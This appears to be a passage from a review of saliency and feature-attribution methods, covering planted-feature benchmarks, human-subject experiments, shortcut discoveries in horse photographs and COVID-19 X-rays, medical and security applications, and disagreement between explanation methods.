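Clark and colleagues then reversed the numbers that represent colours, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The networks learned equally well, but Gradient SHAP and epsilon-rule LRP now generally gave the bright watermark less attribution than the same area without it, as did integrated gradients in most conditions. This is probably because these methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline. Deconvolution and alpha-beta LRP still highlighted the watermark, perhaps because they respond more to its edges.

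A second study changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except deconvolution attributed more to lightness when the image was brighter, whether or not lightness had predicted the class during training. Deconvolution responded to unusual lightness only in networks that had learned to use lightness. It therefore did best on this test, which is odd because in theory it mostly redraws the image. This result is a reason not to rank methods by a single test.

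Clark and colleagues tested one common type of convolutional network, ran the methods at their default settings and discarded the signs of the scores. They conclude that visual salience drove these attributions far more than usefulness for the task. They don't rule out a smaller contribution from what the network learned, and the 2–3% in the table was statistically significant.

### How far planted features resemble natural ones

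Some planted features closely resemble real ones. Hospital X-rays carry tags, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner. But a scanner's effect is probably spread across the whole image, so it may be more like the blurred background that every method had trouble revealing than like a tag in the corner.

Planted features also tend to be simpler than natural ones. Zhou and colleagues made theirs the only useful information in the image, whereas an ordinary network combines many weak, overlapping cues. They suggest using image generators to plant more realistic features. Hesse and colleagues tried adding real backgrounds and textures to their birds, found that the results hardly changed, and left them out, but they recommend testing on natural photographs as well.

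The salience study suggests that conspicuous planted features make attribution methods look better than they are. A map that only highlights bright or sharp-edged structures will also highlight an artificial lesion that stands out from the surrounding tissue. Clark and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks in which the planted feature has the same brightness and contrast as its surroundings.

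## Experiments with people

Tests with random weights or planted watermarks can show that a map is wrong, but not whether a map that passes them helps anyone. To find that out, researchers have to give people explanations and measure what they do with them, but they rarely do. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the whole collection, reported a study with people. A keyword search will miss some studies, but even if this one missed nine out of ten, the share would be only about 7%.

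### What the participants do

Most experiments use one of four tasks:

| Task | Question for the participant | How someone could do well without understanding the model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | What will the model answer here? | By recognising the object, since an accurate model usually names it |
| Spotting errors | Is the model's answer right? | By knowing the subject |
| Choosing between models | Which model would you use? | By going on accuracy alone |
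| Rating | How far do you trust this, or how satisfied are you? | No answer is right or wrong |

Experimenters reduce the effect of prior knowledge by showing equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, or by picking topics that few participants know, such as bird species. When participants have to predict the model's output, experimenters may also hide the explanation during the test. Otherwise, a map that spelled out the predicted class would let participants score perfectly without learning how the model works.

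Ratings are easy to collect, but they measure people's impressions of an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked participants to rate how well they understood the method they were using, with 3 meaning fair and 4 meaning good. The average was 3.7 after they read a description of the method, 3.8 after they used it in the main task and 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

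The participants also said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to switch to it. The average was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as driving. So they valued explanations most for high-risk uses, although the explanations had often failed to help them find mistakes.

### Predicting what a model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, treated understanding as the ability to predict a model's output on new images. Participants saw five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, an attribution map for each. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. The usefulness of a method after K training images is

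Utility(K) = accuracy of people who saw the maps / accuracy of people who did not

so 1 means no benefit. One group saw maps of whatever tends to catch the eye in a picture, made without using the model at all. This control matters because any coloured overlay might make people look harder.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per group. The table gives the average utility over the three rounds:

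| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map, made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. People predicted its output correctly about 62% of the time without maps and about 82% with Grad-CAM. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. For the leaves, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. The choice of map explained about 9% of the variation in scores for the huskies and 4% for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, two ImageNet classes that Colin and colleagues picked because the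 model often confused them.

Their explanation is that a map shows which part of an image the model used, but not which feature of that part. If the map highlights the background, that is enough to identify snow, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the model could have used the ear's shape, colour or width. They support this with the finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The explanation could plausibly extend to breeds of dog or kinds of tumour, but the evidence comes from three tasks, each with its own pair of classes. With 30 people per group, the study could also have missed a small benefit on the fox task.

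### Accepting wrong answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested how well 320 members of the public could spot a classifier's errors. Participants saw a photograph with the label and confidence from a ResNet-34 classifier, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the class. Others saw the three training photographs with the predicted label that were most similar to the one being judged. A further group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier.

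A third of the test images were photographs that the model had labelled correctly and a third were ordinary mistakes. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. These are the percentages of correct decisions:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Breeds of dog |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
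| Prominent-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, even though one kind was made without using the model. People did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone.

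The results change if the adversarial images are left out and the rest are weighted by how often they occur in practice. People shown similar photographs then judged 82.9% of the dog labels correctly, the best result of any group and slightly above the 81.1% achieved by automatically accepting or rejecting labels based on their confidence scores. Heatmaps also looked better on ImageNet, where the automatic rule reached 80.8%, people shown only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people shown a heatmap reached up to 88.8%.

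One reason an explanation can look good on one mix of images and bad on another is *over-reliance*, accepting wrong outputs because an explanation makes them seem justified. Suppose that people without an explanation accept 85% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that an explanation raises these figures to 97.5% and 75%. If the model is right 80% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises from 80% to 83%. If it is right only a third of the time, as in this experiment, the share falls from 68% to 49%, although the explanation affects people in the same way. An experimenter who reported only the first result would call the explanation helpful, even though people accept nearly twice as many wrong answers with it.

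Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people more willing to accept the model's label. On adversarial pictures of dogs, people often accepted a wrong label, since a heatmap over a dog's body is consistent with almost any breed. They cite Bansal and colleagues (2020), who found that explanations also raised acceptance on text tasks, whether or not the model was right.

*HIVE*, often cited as evidence of over-reliance, shows that people believed wrong predictions when given explanations, but not how many they would have believed without them. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies of 50 people each to test Grad-CAM and three image classifiers designed to be interpretable. When people saw a bird photograph with a single prediction and its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The interpretable models did little better, with people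 believing between 53.6% and 64.4% of their wrong predictions. No group worked without explanations. Kim and colleagues had hidden the class names, so such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions for one picture, each with its explanation, and tried to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

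Explanations don't always make people more trusting. Participants who saw the prominent-object maps rejected labels more often than the other groups did. In the spurious-feature experiment of Adebayo and colleagues, some explanations made people more cautious about a faulty classifier.

### Synthetic images against photographs

In experiments on feature visualisation, people predict the behaviour of a unit instead of a whole model. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test of units inside a network. Participants saw nine example images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Ten participants were right 82% of the time when the example images were synthetic,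 made by the method of *Feature Visualization*. They were right 92% of the time, and answered 3.7 seconds faster, when the examples were photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline.

Photographs have an obvious advantage when the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to understand how networks treat natural images. They deliberately made the task easy by taking the new photographs from the two extremes of the channel's activation.

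Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw the same photograph twice, with a plain square covering a different part each time, and chose the version that would activate the channel more. Fifty people took part in each condition. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 67% with synthetic ones and 66–67% with photographs or other alternatives. People can thus reach 60% by guessing, for instance by assuming that the main object matters.

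The photographs' large lead over the synthetic images had disappeared. In the earlier task, the two choices showed different subjects, so participants could often pick the one that resembled the references. They couldn't do this with two copies of one photograph, which probably explains much of the difference. Together, the experiments suggest that synthetic images from this method gave people some useful information about this network, but no more than photographs did.

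In later work, MACO's images helped people with the same covered-photograph task, though that study used only units from the output layer, which stand for known classes. VITAL's user study also favoured its newer images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that neither larger models and datasets nor different architectures and training schemes made individual units easier for people to understand. Cammarata more recently reported that architectural improvements made nearly all units in one layer interpretable, which conflicts with that finding, but did not measure interpretability with this kind of task.

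*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) questions what the task measures. In one trial, corn appears in the least activating images and in one of the two choices. A participant can rule out that choice and be right without any idea what the unit responds to. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study had mentioned that the least activating images were important to their decisions. The 2026 paper's control experiment replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, people should then be right half the time.

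### Who takes part and what they see

Expertise has made less difference than one might expect. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between people who knew about convolutional networks and people who did not. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. Those shown similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time and those shown Grad-CAM maps 68.0%. These results were close to the public's, but groups of five and six people are too small to settle the matter. Both comparisons concerned knowledge of the model rather than of the subject of the images. Most people can recognise everyday objects but not 120 breeds of dog, which may be why a person and a classifier together outperformed the classifier alone more easily on ImageNet than on dog breeds. None of these experiments shows how dog breeders would use the same maps.

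The way an explanation is presented can matter as much as the method. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy with photographs was 73% when participants saw one strongly activating image and 91% when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. With synthetic images, accuracy was about 65% and 72%. The advantage of photographs was therefore about 8 percentage points in the first condition and 19 in the second.

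Researchers testing a complicated explanation must also choose between showing all of it and simplifying it for participants. For a decision tree with 511 decision points in *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues showed participants the model's path down to the last two decisions and asked them to make only those two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid information that such models use, including how strongly they matched each part of the image, and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. If so, a poor result could reflect the simplified version rather than the original explanation. But the full version had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, which is also a finding about the method.

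### Whether computed scores predict human performance

Deletion scores and overlap with human-drawn boxes have so far been poor substitutes for experiments in predicting how well people perform. Colin and colleagues found at best a weak, and possibly negative, relation between deletion scores and utility. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between people's accuracy and three measures of how well a map located the object, and these were near zero except for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation between localisation and people's performance.

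In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared participants' ratings and performance with computed metrics for the same maps. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they studied three photographs with their maps, estimated how often the model classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs the model would get right.

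| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
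| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Before the experiment, Kares and colleagues registered a prediction that people would prefer guided backpropagation and do best with it. The ratings did not differ significantly, and Grad-CAM gave the best estimates of accuracy. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven computed metrics.

Grad-CAM's advantage is small, and part of it may come from how the maps were displayed. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph behind LIME's map was faint and guided backpropagation's map had no photograph behind it. The original photograph did appear above every map, however. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of them helped. Participants predicted wrongly on 37–40% of photographs, not far from the 50% expected from random guessing, although 96% had agreed beforehand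 that they understood how to use the maps.

Some metrics did correlate with people's performance. For guided backpropagation and LIME, people estimated accuracy better on classes where the maps had better deletion scores. But for Grad-CAM and LIME, they unexpectedly did worse where the maps were more stable. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one per class, so a few unusual classes could produce such patterns. Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most. But it tends to redraw the input even when the network's weights are random, which is a strong reason not to use it for audits.

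A newer metric comes with a validation that its title describes as human-centred. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, divide the features by their attribution into the lowest k% and the rest. If A is the model's normal accuracy, A₁ its accuracy with only the higher-ranked features left and A₂ its accuracy with only the lower-ranked ones, then

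EPC(k) = k/100 · (A₁ − A₂) / A

Suppose the top 20% of features are enough to keep accuracy at 0.9, while the other 80% give only 0.3. Then EPC(80) is 0.8 · 0.6/0.9, or about 0.53, compared with the 0.8 that a perfect ranking would normally give. The overall score measures how close the results come to those of a perfect ranking across all values of k.

On film reviews, integrated gradients had the highest score, 0.92, and its ranking of words agreed best with a list of words that people had rated as positive or negative. On photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.80 and Grad-CAM scored 0.20. The box that people had drawn around the object contained 78% of the top-ranked pixels for integrated gradients and 65% for Grad-CAM. But the image scores depended heavily on how the test removed pixels. When the test replaced pixels with a constant value instead of blurring them, Grad-CAM came first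 with 0.21 and integrated gradients scored 0.06.

The validation involved no participants. It compared explanations with annotations that people had made for other purposes, as studies do when they compare heatmaps with radiologists' markings, so it tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Oliva and Lago-Fernández show the difference with a photograph of a parachutist. Grad-CAM's top pixels all lay in the blue sky outside the annotated box, yet the model was still 96% confident of the right class when given only those pixels. Agreement with the boxes also does not establish that an explanation is useful, because such agreement only weakly predicted people's performance in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues.

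## Reports from use in medicine, security and industry

A model's reliance on the photographer's tag in pictures of horses is probably the best-known fault found using an attribution method. Clark and colleagues later imitated the case with planted watermarks. The original case is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone because the researchers also edited the photographs.

### Shortcuts found with heatmaps

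*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark collection of photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

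In this famous example, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The heatmap for the older model, which was not a neural network, highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in years of using the benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model detected a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network's output. These edits show that the older model relied on the tag. LRP alone could not have shown this, because it can highlight a watermark that a network does not rely on.

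Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions. He could not answer when the face was hidden.

Looking through heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy). It computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. For horses, the older model's maps formed four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags on upright photographs and tags on wide ones.

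SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so they had padded each photograph by copying its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Padding with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other change they tried. Sky-blue padding lowered it much less than random colours did. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their shape, so this was a smaller fault than the horse tag.

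### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

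The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. Even before anyone had looked at a heatmap, this drop suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts, but it did not show which ones.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the markers that radiographers use to label the patient's left or right side. The markers differed in style between the two sources, so DeGrave and colleagues tested their effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so the markers' effect did not come merely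 from disturbing the image.

The maps also often highlighted the shoulders. When the researchers moved the collarbone region to the top of the image, the predicted odds rose, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

They also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators altered the lungs, but often also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, which shows that the generators had changed most of what the classifiers used. It does not show which change mattered, so the marker swaps are the more specific test.

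DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. They inferred this share, rather than measuring it directly, from the drop in performance and from shortcuts, such as patient position, that also worked on the Spanish data. Because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital, good results at a second hospital don't prove that a network has learned to recognise the disease.

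Some shortcuts, such as differences in image sharpness, have no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests datasets for such shortcuts instead of explaining a diagnostic model. It checks whether networks that each detect one kind of difference can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance. In COVIDx, an early public collection, the networks for sharpness and contrast both could. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut. The test shows that a shortcut is available to a model, but not that a particular model uses it.

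*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning also affects models for diseases other than COVID-19, and that adding data does not necessarily help.

### Comparisons with radiologists

Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports on a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School that compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. The team used chest X-rays showing ten kinds of abnormality. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to show how closely people agree. The team turned each heatmap into a region by keeping only its brighter parts.

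Overlap was the shared area divided by the total area. The hit rate was how often the brightest point of the map, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

The gap varied greatly between abnormalities. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', while for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, it was 128.1% higher. The maps did worst on small or irregular shapes, as expected from such a coarse method. The network was very good at detecting medical devices such as tubes, but the brightest point of its map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. Rajpurkar's team concluded that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical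 decisions. Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on pneumonia and collapsed lungs and were similarly cautious (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*).

These results show that the maps are poor substitutes for a radiologist's outline, but not whether they are faithful to the network. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung by recognising the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and overlap little with the outline of the collapsed lung. A map that highlighted the lung would score well but hide the network's reliance on the tube. Rajpurkar's team acknowledges that poor overlap could come from either the network or the saliency method.

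A test based on the model's output can also disagree with a visual assessment of the maps. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* applied a form of insertion test, in which a higher score is better, to chest X-rays. Guided integrated gradients scored 0.735, a random mask 0.683 and Grad-CAM 0.594. The paper advises caution with the metric because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused, but those maps may be less faithful to the model.

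### Explaining cancer pathology

Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (August 2026) reported that explanation tools for pathologists "cannot agree on what matters most", but the underlying paper supports a weaker claim.

In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) trained three convolutional networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The data were 220,026 small image patches from tissue slides. The study compared the explanations with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 patches, counting only those the network had classified correctly. It also ran a deletion test and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability of cancer.

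The overlap figures below are for the most accurate network, and the other two columns are averages over all three networks. Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately before combining the channels.

| Method | Overlap with outlines | Average fall in probability | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways to divide the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
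| Deep SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Yesil Science concludes that developers must choose between explanations that look right and explanations that are true to the model. But Grad-CAM++ ranked first for overlap and second in the removal test. Apart from Deep SHAP, the methods rank in the same order on both measures.

The methods also agreed with each other to some extent. The *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, ranged from 0.52 for Grad-CAM and square-grid LIME to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++ and the averaged LIME. Costa da Silva treats the higher values as a sign that the maps show what the networks used. These values are hard to judge without a comparison, because two random regions that each cover half the patch would score about 0.5. The methods could also agree because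 they all highlight conspicuous cell nuclei.

Some of the statistics conflict. The 95% confidence intervals for overlap were 0.515–0.525 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.453–0.467 for Deep SHAP, yet the paper reports no significant difference between them (p = 0.12). With thousands of patches and intervals that narrow, the difference should be highly significant. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and the overlap of its maps, but the values in its tables give about 0.50. With only three networks, neither figure is strong evidence on whether better classifiers have better explanations. No pathologist used the maps to make a diagnosis, and Costa da Silva considers a study of such use necessary before anyone can claim the maps are ready for clinical use.

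### Malware and software vulnerabilities

In security, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) published an early comparison of explanation methods, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They rebuilt four published systems: two that detect malicious Android apps, one that detects malicious PDF files and one that finds vulnerabilities in source code. The networks had only four to six layers, so the results may not apply to today's much larger models.

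They tested six methods, including LEMNA, which was designed for security and fits a mixture of linear models around an input. In the table, a lower deletion area is better. Stability is the share of top features that stayed the same when they reran a method on the same input. All figures are averages over the four systems.

| Method | Deletion area | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
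| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The model-agnostic methods were unstable because they rely on random samples of altered inputs. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 samples, while some apps had about 520,000 features, so more samples would probably have helped.

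Another problem is that removing random features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so nearly all the altered versions get the same label and the surrogate model has nothing to fit. More samples might not fix this. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. An attacker might be able to exploit such gaps.

The explanations also pointed to questionable features in all four datasets. The PDF detector relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible warning sign, but an attacker might avoid detection by hiding it or leaving it out. The detector also used the number of US letter-sized boxes in a file, which has little to do with security. The vulnerability finder gave high scores to semicolons and brackets. One of the Android detectors, however, picked out the code that a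 family of malware used to intercept text messages.

Warnecke and colleagues supported the JavaScript finding by counting how often JavaScript occurred in each class. The counts show that the shortcut was available. Editing malicious files and rerunning the detector, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag, would have better tested whether an attacker could use the shortcut.

### Who uses explanations in companies

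For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Most of the explanations in use were for the engineers who had built the model, mainly to help them debug it, and few reached the people affected by the model's decisions. The shortcut discoveries fit this pattern, since the heatmaps were read by researchers looking for faults rather than doctors treating patients. Interviews can show what people use explanations for, but not whether the debugging worked.

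Engineers can usually choose any method because they have the whole network. An outside auditor may only be able to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Warnecke and colleagues trained a substitute network on those outputs and explained the substitute with LRP. About 70% of the ten most important features matched those of the original network for one of the Android detectors, and about 55% matched for the PDF detector. An auditor who relied on the substitute could miss several features that were important to the original network's decisions.

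### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Researchers have little reason to publish cases where they found nothing in the heatmaps, so the known successes don't show how often the approach works. Heatmaps that show no sign of a shortcut are also weak evidence that a model has none. *ViTCNN*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing women's diseases from medical images, reports that an expert checked a subset of Grad-CAM and LIME explanations, and concludes from this that the model relies on clinically meaningful regions and not on background artefacts. But a check like this could easily miss a difference in sharpness across the whole image, and people who were looking for faults missed the aeroplane shortcut in a manual inspection.

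None of these reports has a comparison group that looked for faults without heatmaps. A radiologist who saw the two sources of COVID-19 X-rays side by side might have noticed the different markers without a heatmap. The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues did include people who saw no explanations, but it asked them to rate a classifier rather than find its faults.

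## Surveys and guides: how to choose a method

Two attribution methods will probably give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens and asked practitioners how they handle it.

They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. The data scientists were concerned when two methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One participant had seen a case where a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

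### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose two explanations of a credit decision have these top four features, in order, with the sign of each score:

- Explanation A: income (+), debt (−), age (+), savings (+)
- Explanation B: income (+), debt (+), job (+), age (+)

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top fours | 3/4 |
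| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of order among chosen features (income, debt, age) | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen features in the same order | 3/3 |

The two explanations agree perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the measure.

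The experiments compared LIME, KernelSHAP, raw gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it can't fall below 0.6 here, because any two selections of five features out of seven share at least three.

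The methods disagreed more on text. For a news article classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, disagreement depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

On the tabular data, raw gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is roughly what one would expect, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for each method to find the true explanation, which may account for part of the disagreement. But methods can disagree even if every one of them is exact, as in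 the running example.

### How practitioners settle it

In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0% of the cases where that was an option. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition is a poor reason to choose an explanation when looking for faults, since an accurate explanation of a faulty model should look odd.

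Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no answer, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable level of agreement. This may help a company avoid questions about conflicting explanations, but it also changes the model, and two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

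### Surveys that sort the methods

Most surveys sort methods by three properties: whether they need access to the model's internals, whether they explain one prediction or general behaviour, and what they produce. Carrillo and colleagues further divide the model-agnostic methods into those that alter the input and those that compare it with other cases, such as counterfactuals. Their table is a convenient index of each method's scope, year and number of citations, though citation counts measure popularity rather than whether a method works.

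Samek and colleagues cover four families (surrogates, occlusion, gradients and LRP) and compare three methods in more detail. For ResNet-50 they report:

| Method | Access needed | Average size of the heatmap file, in bytes | Explanations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs | 694 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | Gradients | 5,978 | 8.7 |
| LRP | Every layer | 2,928 | 188.7 |

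Samek and colleagues use a map's file size as a rough guide to its readability, because simple images compress well. A blank map would do best, so the measure is only useful for methods that have already passed some test of faithfulness. They also ran a deletion test, in which integrated gradients lowered the score fastest at first and then stalled. With 10% of its pixels removed, a picture of a dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact. They conclude that integrated gradients had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern it recognised.

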